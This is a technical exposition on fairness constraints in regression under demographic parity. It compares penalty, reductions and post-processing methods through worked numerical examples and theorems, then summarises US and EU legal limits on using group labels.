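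Suppose two equally sized groups have average predictions 10 apart, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group. The correlation between prediction and group is then 0.71. The most accurate way to halve it is to narrow the gap to about 4.6 and stretch the predictions within each group by about 21%. This gives an excess risk of 8.5, compared with 9.7 from narrowing the gap alone. But the stretching makes individual predictions worse and brings nobody closer to their counterpart in the other group, so it is hard to see it as a gain in fairness.

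Correlation-based limits are also non-convex. Two predictors can each have a low correlation with the group while their average has a high one, if their variation within groups cancels out. *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (Komiyama et al., 2018) studies these limits for linear least squares.

Kernel methods can detect more general kinds of dependence. *Fair Kernel Learning* (2017), by Pérez-Suay and colleagues, adds a penalty called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to the training loss. In its simplest, linear form, the penalty is the squared covariance between the predictions and the group label. In the running example, with the label coded as 0 or 1, the covariance is 2.5 and the penalty is 6.25. This version still ignores differences in spread. If we add the square of the prediction as a second feature, the penalty also compares the groups'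 average squares, and so their spreads. A kernel implicitly adds a very large set of features, and with a suitable kernel the penalty is zero only at exact parity.

For linear regression, *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) shows that the HSIC penalty is a weighted norm of the coefficients, with heavier weights on features that vary with the sensitive attribute. The penalized regression is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression with a different prior, so fitting it is only slightly harder than fitting ordinary ridge regression. Oneto and colleagues (2019) also kept kernel regression manageable by replacing parity with a linearized condition. Kernel penalties are hard to interpret, however, because an HSIC of 0.02 doesn't translate into a difference in salaries or pass rates.

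### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues limit the KS distance during training, and their method works with many types of model and loss. They treat a score between 0 and 1 as a series of yes-or-no classifications. With a grid of 40 values, a score of 0.5 means yes at the thresholds 1/40 to 20/40 and no at the rest. Parity at all thresholds then becomes ordinary classification parity at each one, and rounding to N values adds at most 1/N to the loss. The algorithm is a game between a learner, which chooses models, and a constraint player, which sets a weight for each group at each threshold:

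1. Start with equal weights.
2. Train a model to minimize its loss plus the weighted differences in pass rates.
3. Raise the weights where the differences exceed the limit and lower them where they don't.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither player could gain more than a small amount by departing from its average choice so far.
5. Keep all the models, and for each prediction pick one of them at random.

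Solving step 2 directly requires a copy of each person's data for every threshold, so 20,000 people and 40 thresholds produce 800,000 rows. A faster version computes each person's best score given their outcome, their group and the current weights, then fits an ordinary regression to these scores. For example, if too few people in group A have scores above 0.5, the best scores for some people in that group rise from just below 0.5 to 0.5.

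The guarantee applies when step 2 finds the best model, so it does not cover the faster, heuristic version of that step. For model classes that are not too flexible, the loss is then within order 1/√n of that of the best randomized predictor that meets the limit, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each group's violation exceeds the limit by at most order 1/√n_a, where n_a is the group's size. Randomization makes this guarantee possible because a mixture's loss and pass rates are averages over its models. Penalty methods with local minima have no such guarantee. The bound on the number of rounds grows roughly as n², which is too large to be a useful guide to running time.

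A randomized mixture of models may be fair only because one model's bias toward A offsets another's bias toward B. A firm that draws one model and keeps it could therefore end up with an unfair one. If it draws a new model each time, the same person may get different scores on different days.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on income, law school and crime data, and on random subsets of 2,000 people from the two larger datasets. They trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. The method greatly reduced disparity with little effect on the loss, except on the crime data, where the trade-off was steeper. In the least-squares tasks, it did better than a linear model constrained to have zero correlation with the group. In the logistic tasks, it did slightly worse than an older reduction that enforces parity at a single threshold, although the difference was statistically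 significant only on the full income data. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this gap to the heuristic used in step 2. The experiments predate the barycenter method and so don't include it.

### Limits on each group's error

The same paper gives a simpler algorithm for bounded group loss, which limits each group's average error. The algorithm needs no thresholds, and each round is an ordinary regression that gives more weight to groups whose error is above the limit. When no model meets the limits, Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that a group needs more data or better features.

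*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025; last revised October 2026) maps the trade-off for a single linear model that serves two groups, where unfairness is the difference between the groups' errors. Usually, the fairest model lies between the two groups' own best models. Minimizing a weighted sum of the groups' errors, with weights λ and 1 − λ, for every λ from 0 to 1 then traces the whole frontier. If the model could use the group label freely, each group could have its own best model, and improving one group's predictions would not worsen the other's.

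They also show that estimating the model from limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the developer may get a different trade-off from the one they intended. If the groups' features follow unknown distributions and their coefficients differ widely, collecting similar amounts of data from both groups is best, even when the developer cares more about one of them. None of this limits the gap between the groups' predictions, so this frontier describes a different trade-off from the W2 frontier.

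### Mutual information and adversaries

Mutual information measures how much we can learn about a person's group from their prediction. In the running example, a person is equally likely to be in A or B before we see their score, which is one bit of uncertainty. Everyone who scores 10 or 20 is in A, and everyone who scores 14 or 46 is in B. The remaining third of people score 30, and we remain just as uncertain about their group. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 of a bit. It is zero exactly when parity holds. Chzhen and Schreuder list it among the relaxations of parity in use by 2020.

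An adversarial penalty replaces the calculation with a second model, the adversary, trained to predict the group from the main model's score. The main model is trained to predict the outcome well while making the adversary inaccurate. If the adversary outputs probabilities and is optimal, its log loss improves on guessing without the score by exactly the mutual information between score and group. A weaker adversary enforces a weaker form of fairness. For example, a linear one with squared loss can detect only a difference in averages. An adversary that is too flexible can memorize which scores belong to which people and find group differences that don't exist in the population. As in the reductions method, two players train against each other, but with neural networks there is generally no guarantee that they settle at the best trade-off.

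Mutual information also ignores how far apart the scores are. If we raise the score of 30 in B to 30.01, each score occurs in only one group and the measure jumps to a full bit, although nobody's salary has changed noticeably.

### Recalibration on a grid

*Fair Regression via Plug-in Estimator and Recalibration With Statistical Guarantees* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) describes another post-processing method, from the same team and year as the barycenter method. It rounds every prediction to a grid of 2L + 1 values and requires each value to be equally common in both groups, which makes the total variation (TV) distance between the groups zero. The TV distance is the largest difference, over all sets of values, between the two groups' shares of people whose predictions fall in the set. KS considers only the sets of values below a cut-off, so the TV distance is never smaller than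 KS.

Suppose predictions can only be 20 or 30, and the values of f\* are spread evenly from 10 to 30 in group A and from 20 to 40 in group B. Ordinary rounding, with a cutoff of 25, gives 30 to a quarter of A and three quarters of B. The recalibrated rule uses cutoffs of 20 for A and 30 for B, so half of each group gets 30. In general, the method assigns an adjustment to each grid value, which it adds for one group and subtracts for the other. Each person gets the grid value that minimizes the squared difference from f\*, weighted by group share, plus the signed adjustment. Finding the adjustments is a convex problem that requires features and group labels but no outcomes.

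The expected TV distance is at most of order √(L/N) for N unlabeled people, whatever the quality of the base model. The bound on the excess risk is the sum of the base model's error, an estimation error of order L/√N, and a rounding error of order 1/L. Chzhen and colleagues suggest an L of about N^(1/4). The fairness bound then shrinks as N^(−3/8), more slowly than the N^(−1/2) bound for their rank correction, but TV is a stricter distance.

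In Chzhen and colleagues' tests on the crime data, recalibrating a random forest raised the mean squared error from 0.020 to 0.031 and reduced their measure of disparity from 0.076 to 0.016. With the same base model, the reductions method had an error of 0.030 and a disparity of 0.022, so it was slightly more accurate but less fair. The tuning favoured fairness by picking the fairest settings among those with nearly the best accuracy. A finer grid improved both accuracy and fairness on these data, although the theoretical bound on fairness gets worse as the grid gets finer. Chzhen and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds could be tighter.

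A recent successor, the method of Charpentier and colleagues, uses a similar grid and Lagrange multipliers but fixes the groups' shares at only a few cut-offs. Another version requires the groups to match at every cut-off between two bounds. In simulations, this version concentrated the correction between the bounds and left the tails comparatively unaffected. They cite He and colleagues (2025), who pursue the same aim during training, using constraints that are differences between convex functions.

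### Privacy and the number of bins

A rank correction stores information about the people in its calibration data. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses differential privacy to limit what the correction can reveal about them. Replacing one person's record can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

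Their algorithm sorts each group's predictions into k bins and adds random noise to each count. It then computes the barycenter of the noisy histograms and moves people between bins, at random where necessary. The noise is typically about 2/ε people per bin. This hardly matters at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 it is about 20 people per bin. That is more than the average of about 17 per bin in the smallest group in their law school data, which had 628 people for calibration split across 36 bins.

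Using fewer bins always improves the bound on unfairness, but using too few reduces accuracy. With k bins, rounding adds an error of order 1/k, while the total noise grows with k. Without strict privacy, the error is lowest when k is about n^(1/3). The bound on unfairness contains only the noise, because rounding does not make the groups' distributions differ. With a single bin, everyone gets the same prediction and parity is exact.

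Xian and colleagues confirmed this on the law school data, which cover 21,983 people in four racial groups. At ε = 0.1, using 60 bins was worse than using 36 at almost every point of the trade-off. One bin gave exact parity with a mean squared error of 0.68, but this is more error than parity requires, because the method then predicts the midpoint of the grade scale instead of the average grade. Privacy made little difference except at the strictest privacy levels or with very many bins. Aiming for exact parity often raised the error without improving fairness, because the correction was fitting noise. Xian and colleagues applied the correction to the actual outcomes to isolate its effect, so these errors are not those of a working model.

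*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* involves a similar choice. It divides people into intervals of the hidden trait, and using more intervals reduces the bias but leaves fewer people in each. The error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/3), and a matching lower bound rules out a faster rate.

### Why KS and total variation have no simple frontier

Under U, one formula gives the cost of each relaxation level for any data. Nobody has found a similar formula for KS or TV. Chzhen and Schreuder attribute this to a mismatch in geometry. Squared error depends on how far predictions move, while KS and TV depend only on how many people are on each side of a cut-off or at each value. The table shows what happens in the running example when we go halfway to exact parity, and when we multiply all scores by ten:

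| Measure | Original scores | Halfway to parity | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| W2 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 111 |
| Correlation with group | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| KS | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TV | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Halving every gap leaves KS unchanged, but it increases TV and mutual information because the two people who both scored 30 now have different scores. The effect is less extreme with smooth distributions, but moving people part of the way toward parity can still reduce KS inefficiently.

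Under a KS limit, the most accurate predictor moves each group's distribution to a new one, and all the new distributions must lie within half the permitted KS distance of a common distribution. Xian and colleagues proved that the predictor's excess risk is the smallest weighted sum of squared W2 distances between the original and new distributions that this constraint allows. They approximate the solution by linear programming on a grid.

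In simple cases we can solve it by hand. Take two equal groups, with everyone in A at 20 and everyone in B at 30. The cheapest way to halve KS is to move half of each group to 25 and leave the rest alone. Now suppose instead that A is spread evenly from 0 to 50 and B from 10 to 60. The solution leaves the lowest tenth of A and the highest tenth of B where they are and moves everyone else by 2.5. The excess risks are:

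| Requirement | A at 20, B at 30 | A from 0 to 50, B from 10 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parity | 25 | 25 |
| Half the original W2 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Half the original KS | 12.5 | 5.6 |

Exact parity reduces accuracy equally in both cases, as does halving W2. Halving KS causes 50% of the accuracy loss of exact parity in one case and 22.5% in the other. The loss from reducing KS depends on the whole shape of the distributions, so it can't be calculated from only the loss at exact parity and the share of KS that remains.

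A developer could instead control U and rely on it to keep KS small. The bound of Chzhen and Schreuder, mentioned earlier, is

sum of the groups' KS distances to the whole population ≤ (1/p_min) √(8C) U^(1/4)

where p_min is the smallest group's share and C is the weighted average of the highest densities of predictions in each group. It does not change with the units, since C falls and U rises when we stretch the scale. But it can be very loose. In the example with evenly spread groups, C is 0.02 and U is 25, so the bound is 1.79. The actual sum is 0.2, and with two equal groups it can never exceed 1. To guarantee a sum of 0.2 from this bound alone, the developer would have to reduce the gap between the groups from 10 to about 0.125. The bound also requires C to be finite, which rules out models such as decision trees. If a rule or contract sets a limit in terms of KS, it is safer to measure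 KS directly.

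## Can training for fairness beat correcting predictions afterwards, in theory?

Training for fairness cannot beat correcting predictions afterwards under squared loss if the population is fully known and the model can take any form, because both approaches lead to the same predictors. Training can do better when the base model discards information that a fair predictor needs. Both statements assume that the predictor may use the group label. Without the label, a correction cannot be based on people's ranks within their own groups and needs a different algorithm, such as the one in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024).

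### Where the two routes meet

A developer who trains with a penalty minimizes R + λU. A developer who corrects a finished model mixes f\* and the exactly fair g\* in the proportions √α and 1 − √α. Every point on the frontier satisfies √R + √U = √U(f\*). Write r for √R, u for √U and c for their sum. The penalized problem is then to minimize r² + λu² subject to r + u = c. Substituting r = c − u and setting the derivative to zero gives c − u = λu, so

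u = c/(1 + λ), which means √α = 1/(1 + λ)

Chzhen and Schreuder proved that the two predictors then agree for every person, and not only in their total error and unfairness. In the running example, where U(f\*) = 31, the penalty has these effects:

| λ | Share of the W2 gap kept | Share of the full price paid | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 11% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 7.75 |
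| 3 | 0.25 | 56% | 17.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 81% | 25.1 |

To reach a given α, the developer sets λ = 1/√α − 1.

Many training methods penalize W2² instead of U. For two groups with population shares p and 1 − p, U = p(1 − p) W2², so a penalty of μW2² equals a penalty of λU with λ = μ/(p(1 − p)). λ is 4μ for groups of equal size and about 11μ if one group is a tenth of the population.

A penalty can single out every point on a frontier only if the frontier is strictly convex, as it is for U. With the KS distance, the frontier can be a straight line. In the earlier example of two equal groups, with everyone in A at 20 and everyone in B at 30, reducing KS from 1 to k adds 25(1 − k) to the mean squared error. Minimizing 25(1 − k) + λk gives k = 1 when λ is below 25 and k = 0 when λ is above 25. The developer therefore gets either no correction or exact parity, and has to constrain KS directly, for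 example by requiring KS ≤ 1/2, to get anything in between.

### What limited data allow

Nobody knows f\* exactly, so one approach might still make better use of a finite sample than the other. Chzhen and Schreuder's lower bound on the excess risk of any reliably fair estimator limits that advantage. The bound applies however the estimator is built from data, including by training with any penalty.

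The bound requires the values of f\* to have finite variance and no ties within any group. It also requires the method to meet the fairness limit with high probability in every population under consideration. A method that meets the limit only on average, or only in the populations its developer expects, could have a lower error.

Chzhen and Schreuder matched this bound in their linear model with group offsets, using an estimator that fits ordinary least squares and then shrinks the offsets. In that model, fitting first and correcting later is as good as any method, up to a constant factor. But the theorem's assumptions are narrow. The features and noise must be normally distributed, the slopes must be the same in every group, and the developer must know the noise variance or an upper limit on it. The theorem also needs a large sample, about 3,100 people for 10 features, five groups and 95%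 confidence, while the simulations used 500.

The upper and lower bounds on the squared estimation error match only up to a constant factor, which is several thousand or more, so a method that halved the error of this estimator would not contradict the theorem.

Chzhen and Schreuder did not settle whether their general correction, which works with any base model, is optimal. Its guarantee for average absolute error resembles the earlier guarantee by Chzhen and colleagues, but its guarantee for root-mean-square error is weaker. The weaker guarantee depends either on the base model's largest error or on the square root of its average error, which shrinks more slowly than the average error itself (the square root of 0.01 is 0.1).

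### When a correction is optimal

Fukuchi (2025) proved a much more general result in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*. A regression method is minimax optimal for a set of populations if no other method has a smaller worst-case expected error over that set. Fukuchi showed that correcting the predictions of a minimax-optimal ordinary regression gives a minimax-optimal fair regression, provided that learning the correction is no harder than learning the regression.

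The algorithm has the same structure as Chzhen and colleagues' rank correction. It fits the ordinary regression on half of each group's data and uses the other half to estimate the correction, the increasing function that moves the group's predictions onto the barycenter.

Error here means the squared distance from the best exactly fair predictor g\*, averaged over the groups. The theorem places the smallest worst-case error of any fair method between two limits. It is at least the error of the best ordinary regression on all n people. It is at most a constant times

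L² × (average over groups of the ordinary regression error in that group) + (error in estimating the correction)

L is the correction's steepest slope. If the correction stretches a group's predictions by a factor of two, it also doubles the base model's errors, which quadruples the squared errors.

The lower limit follows from the case where the groups are identical. Parity then doesn't reduce accuracy, and g\* equals f\*. Averaging a fair method's predictors over the groups gives an ordinary regression estimate, which can't beat the best ordinary method. So fair regression is never easier than ordinary regression in the worst case.

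The correction can be learned faster than the ordinary regression. Suppose f\* has two derivatives and depends on five features. The best possible squared error then shrinks at a rate of about n^(−4/9). The correction is a function of a single number, so if it also has two derivatives, its error shrinks at about n^(−4/5). With 10,000 people, these rates give 0.017 and 0.0006 before constants, so the ordinary regression accounts for nearly all of the error. The earlier bound of Chzhen and colleagues gives rates no faster than n^(−1/2).

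The theorem's conditions exclude more than they seem to at first:

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Outcomes lie in a bounded range | Normally distributed outcomes |
| The values of f\* have a density in each group | Many people in a group with the same value |
| Every possible feature distribution can occur with every possible outcome distribution | Advance knowledge that links the two |
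| Swapping the groups gives another possible population | Knowing in advance which group has higher outcomes |
| The average of two possible regression functions is also possible | Sets such as "functions of any one feature" |
| The correction's slope lies between 1/L and L | Groups that bunch up at ranks where others spread out without limit |
| The variance of any smooth function of the predictions is at most a constant times its mean squared slope | Predictions in separate clusters with a gap between them |
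| Simple functions approximate the correction at a known rate | Very irregular corrections |

The developer must also know the group weights, and the rates match only if each group's sample size is roughly proportional to its weight.

Fukuchi requires parity only in the limit of infinite data, but the correction of Chzhen and Schreuder satisfies it exactly at any sample size, if we average over the possible samples as well as over people. Fukuchi also notes that estimating the correction may be computationally hard, and that nobody has worked out the convergence rate of the easier approximate version.

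Minimax optimality concerns the worst population in a set and ignores constant factors. Suppose five equally large groups share the same slopes in a linear model. Fitting each group separately, as the algorithm does, makes the squared error about five times as large as fitting them together, yet both approaches are optimal under the theorem. This example doesn't favor a fairness penalty, because a developer could also pool the groups when fitting the base model. But it shows that the theorem doesn't determine which of two methods will do better on a given dataset.

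### Estimating the whole curve

A developer usually wants to see the whole trade-off before choosing a point on it. Estimating the whole frontier between f\* and g\* requires little extra theory, because every point on it is a mixture of the two. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square error in estimating any point is therefore at most the larger of the errors in estimating f\* and g\*.

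Fallah and colleagues study the frontier between the errors of two groups under one linear model that ignores the group label. They prove that the estimated pair of group errors is close to the intended pair for all weightings of the two groups at once, so a developer can compare models across the whole frontier and choose the weight afterwards. With d features and samples of size n_A and n_B from the two groups, the distance between the pairs is of order √(d/n_A) + √(d/n_B). The proof requires light-tailed features that don't concentrate near any plane, and light-tailed noise that is independent of the features.

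For a single weight chosen in advance, the loss in the weighted error is much smaller, of order d/n. Small mistakes in the coefficients have a first-order effect on each group's error, but these effects cancel only in the weighted sum, because the optimal coefficients minimize it.

Their results also bear on whether to build a trade-off into training. With one feature and no intercept, the best common slope is

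(w s_A b_A + (1 − w) s_B b_B) / (w s_A + (1 − w) s_B)

where w is the weight on group A's error, b_A and b_B are the groups' own best slopes, and s_A and s_B are the averages of the squared feature. Training one model on the weighted loss gives exactly this formula with sample values in place of the true ones. It is therefore the same as fitting each group separately and combining the results.

Suppose the groups' slopes are 1 and 3, the weights are equal, and both averages are truly 1. The best common slope is then 2. If the sample averages are 1.2 and 0.8, training on the weighted loss gives 1.8, even if it estimates both groups' slopes perfectly. A developer who knows the true averages, for example from many records without outcomes, can use them when combining the two fits. Fallah and colleagues prove that no estimator has a smaller worst-case loss than this approach when the true averages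 are known. When they are unknown, training on the weighted loss is optimal up to a constant factor. Separating the fit from the trade-off can therefore help because it lets the developer use extra data.

### A case where training wins

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs an example in which correcting the best possible classifier produces a useless one. The paper's fairness criterion is equalized odds, which compares the groups only among people with the same true outcome.

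The outcome Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The group label A equals Y for 90% of people and a feature X equals Y for 80%, and the two err independently. (The original example allows other percentages.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. The classifier with the fewest errors trusts the more reliable input. When A and X disagree, A is right 69% of the time, so the best prediction is always A, with an error rate of 10%.
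2. This violates equalized odds completely. Among people with Y = 1, everyone in group 1 gets a 1 and everyone in group 0 gets a 0.
3. A correction works from the prediction and the group label. Here they are identical, so the correction knows nothing about a person except their group.
4. To treat the groups alike, the correction must therefore ignore the only information it has. It can do no better than guess, with an error rate of 50%.
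5. Predicting X would have satisfied equalized odds, because X is independent of A once we know Y. Its error rate is 20%.

The correction fails because the base model outputs only a yes or a no. If it had output probabilities, people in group 1 would have scored 0.97 if X = 1 and 0.69 if X = 0. The correction could have used these scores to infer X and recover the good classifier. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that, for binary outcomes, correcting the best unrestricted squared-loss predictor gives the best fair classifier.

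Woodworth and colleagues therefore give another example, with squared loss and a restricted model. If a linear model may use only one input, training selects A, and the squared error is 0.09. The correction again has to predict 0.5 for everyone, with an error of 0.25. Training under the fairness constraint would select X instead, with an error of 0.16. A cap on the total size of the coefficients, a common form of regularization, can have the same effect.

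### Does the counterexample carry over to parity?

In the example as it stands, training under the fairness constraint does no better than correcting predictions afterwards. X is correlated with the group, since 74% of group 1 and only 26% of group 0 have X = 1. Among models that use only X, only a constant therefore satisfies demographic parity.

A small change makes the example work. Let the group label S and the feature X be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

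P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5 S + 0.3 X

A predictor based on X now satisfies parity exactly. The average errors are:

| Base model | Error of the base model | After correction | Trained for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, both inputs | 0.165 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Squared loss, one input | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| Absolute error, both inputs | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

With squared loss and both X and group membership as inputs, training for fairness and correcting predictions afterwards give the same predictions, as the theory requires. For X = 0 and X = 1, the base model predicts 0.1 and 0.4 in one group and 0.6 and 0.9 in the other. Averaging across groups at equal ranks gives (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35 for X = 0 and (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65 for X = 1.

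When limited to one input, the base model chooses S because S explains more of the outcome than X. Everyone in a group then gets the same prediction, and the correction gives everyone 0.5. Training for parity chooses X, which here gives the best fair predictor of any kind. More generally, parity removes the differences between groups, so a model with limited capacity wastes any capacity it uses to predict them. For example, a shallow decision tree can split on the group label instead of on a feature that ranks people within their group. The rank correction can't fix this because it keeps the base model's order within each group.

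In the example, a developer could easily avoid this weakness by fitting a separate one-input model in each group. Both models would have to use X, and the correction would then be optimal again.

Correcting predictions afterwards can also match training for fairness when the model is restricted. Woodworth and colleagues prove that it loses no accuracy by comparison for linear models with squared loss and a weaker version of equalized odds that uses only correlations. Similarly, if fairness means equal average predictions and a linear model includes an intercept and the group label, the best fair model is the ordinary least-squares fit with each group's predictions shifted to the overall mean. The shift is a linear function of the group label, so the corrected model is still linear.

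### When the loss does not match

The last row of the table shows that correcting predictions afterwards can fail even when the model is unrestricted. Under absolute error, the best prediction for a yes-or-no outcome is the more likely value, which here is always S. This loses the ranking within groups, so the correction can do no better than guessing.

The remedy is to rank people with a squared-loss model first. The value at each rank is then chosen to suit the intended loss, as Feng and colleagues do. In the example, this assigns 0 to the lower half of each group and 1 to the upper half, with an error of 0.35.

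Even with a correct ranking, averaging can give values that don't minimize absolute error. In the earlier middle-rank example, with A at 20% of the population and outcomes very close to 20 in A and 30 in B, the usual correction predicts 28 and has an average absolute error of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. Predicting the median, 30, has an error of only 2. Training to minimize absolute error under a parity constraint could find this value, but so could a correction designed for absolute error.

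### How much can a poor base model cost?

Under squared loss, the triangle inequality limits how much training for fairness can gain over an exact correction afterwards. Let e be the root-mean-square distance between the base model and f\*. The base model is at most √U(f\*) + e from the nearest exactly fair predictor, so that predictor is at most √U(f\*) + 2e from f\*. No exactly fair predictor is closer to f\* than √U(f\*), so training for fairness can reduce the root-mean-square distance from f\* by at most 2e compared with an exact correction.

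In the running example, the best fair predictor has an excess risk of 31. If the base model's error e is 0.1, correcting its predictions gives an excess risk of at most 33.3. If e is 1, the limit is 57.3. These limits are worst cases, and a large e does not mean that training for fairness would do better, because a penalized model fitted to the same data often has the same weaknesses. It does better only if the penalty makes it learn something about people's order within groups that the base model missed.

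### Training first and correcting afterwards

A developer can also train for fairness and then correct the predictions, as Woodworth and colleagues recommend for equalized odds. They train a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then use the other half to correct its predictions. If the trained classifier's error rates still differ between groups by two percentage points, an ideal correction raises the overall error rate by at most two points.

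The correction also has a statistical advantage. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case where a trained model's fairness violation on new people grows with the number of candidate models. After the correction, their bound on unfairness depends on the number of people in the rarest combination of group and outcome, and no longer on how flexible the model is.

Combining the two steps also loses nothing in the ideal regression case. If training with a W2 penalty reaches a point on the frontier, correcting the remaining gap gives exactly g\*, because g\* is the fair predictor nearest to every point on that frontier.

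Finding the best constrained model may be infeasible, though. Woodworth and colleagues prove, under a standard kind of complexity assumption, that any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case to do nearly as well as the best linear classifier with equalized odds. Their theorem does not cover parity in regression, but Wasserstein penalties have local minima. In practice, a trained model may therefore fall short of the optimum that gives training its advantage in these examples.

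## What changes when the group label cannot be used at prediction?

The rank correction needs the group label of every new person. A model trained with a fairness penalty needs group labels only for its training data and can then predict from the features alone, as OT-FairBoost does. This is the strongest practical argument for in-processing, because the label is often missing at prediction, and the law may forbid using it even when it is available.

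### What the law allows

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another without good reason. A correction that uses the group label risks being disparate treatment even if it is meant to reduce disparate impact.

US law forbids a practice very close to the rank correction in hiring. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported applicants' scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. Congress ended this with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which added Section 703(l) to Title VII. The section forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers selection and promotion, while salaries fall under Title VII's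 general ban on disparate treatment.

It is less clear whether an employer may use labels only in training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. It added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Adding a penalty in training looks more like designing a test, while correcting finished scores looks more like altering results. But this is only an analogy, and a court could still object to a model whose weights depend on race.

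Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. It also generally forbids them to ask about these attributes, with exceptions such as home loans. Many lenders therefore have no labels for training either, so in-processing loses much of its advantage. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, however, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

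Federal policy has recently turned against disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. The proposal to rescind federal hiring guidelines is part of the same shift. These changes weaken legal pressure for parity, but they do not make it easier to use the group label.

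Under EU Directive 2004/113, insurers may not charge individuals different premiums based on their sex. The Court of Justice struck down the exemption to this rule in its *Test-Achats* judgment of 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012. Under the rank correction, a man and a woman with identical features would pay different premiums, so the correction conflicts with the rule even though it equalizes the premium distributions of men and women. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size in car insurance, if they are risk factors in their own right.

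The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex. Its Article 22 adds limits on fully automated decisions based on such data. The AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and requires them to delete the data after correcting the bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems. The exception suits a method that uses labels only during training or calibration better than one that needs every new person's label.

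### An example where the score is not enough

Suppose the regression function is x₁ + x₂. The first feature is x₁ = S + noise, where S is the group, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, so x₂ contains no information about the group. The scores in each group then have a variance of 2, with a mean of 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Four simple predictors are:

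| Predictor | Needs the label | Satisfies parity | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | No | No | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − S | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| x₂ | No | Yes | 2 |
| 0 for everyone | No | Yes | 3 |

The second is the group-aware optimum. If a correction may use only the score and must keep people in order, it can reach parity only by giving everyone the same prediction, with an excess risk of 3. This is because the +1 group has more people above every cut-off than the −1 group, and a correction that keeps the order cannot change that. A model trained to use only x₂ is fair with an excess risk of 2, so in this example training a fair model gives a lower risk than correcting the score.

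But a correction that can use the features as well as the score can subtract x₁ from the score to get x₂, the same predictor as the trained model. In this example, training has an advantage only over a developer who receives scores without features, for instance from a vendor.

It is possible to do slightly better than x₂. Parity requires at least equal averages, so the change δ(x) that we make to the score has to close the gap of 2 between the groups' averages, which means E[S δ(x)] = −1. Since δ depends only on the features, we can replace S by the best guess of S from the features, which is tanh(x₁). This guess is near 0 when x₁ is near 0 and approaches ±1 when x₁ is far from it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

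E[δ(x)²] ≥ 1 / E[tanh²(x₁)] ≈ 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82

The predictor x₁ + x₂ − 1.82 tanh(x₁) reaches this bound, but it equalizes only the groups' average predictions. The best group-blind predictor with full parity therefore has an excess risk between 1.82 and 2, compared with 1 for the best group-aware predictor.

The difference can be much larger when the groups are close together. Suppose x₁ = 0.1 S + noise, so the groups' averages differ by only 0.2. Parity then increases the error by 0.01 with the label and by about 1.01 without it. Without the label, closing even a small gap requires changing everyone's prediction a lot, because the features barely distinguish the groups. The increase in error stays near 1 however small the gap is, and drops to zero only if the gap is exactly zero. A developer who cannot use the label and whose groups are already close should therefore accept a small gap instead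 of insisting on exact parity.

### Zhao's lower bound

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, derived a lower bound on the error of any fair predictor, with group-blind predictors in mind. Define the error within a group as (E|g − Y|^p)^(1/p), which for p = 2 is the root-mean-square error. If g satisfies parity, then

error in group A + error in group B ≥ W_p(outcomes in A, outcomes in B)

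Each group's error is at least the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of its outcomes and its predictions. Parity gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, so by the triangle inequality their errors add up to at least W_p, the distance between the two groups' outcome distributions. The error in the whole population is therefore at least the smaller group's share times W_p. Zhao points out that this bound can be small when one group is small, even if that group's own error is large, and recommends reporting the unweighted average of the two groups' errors.

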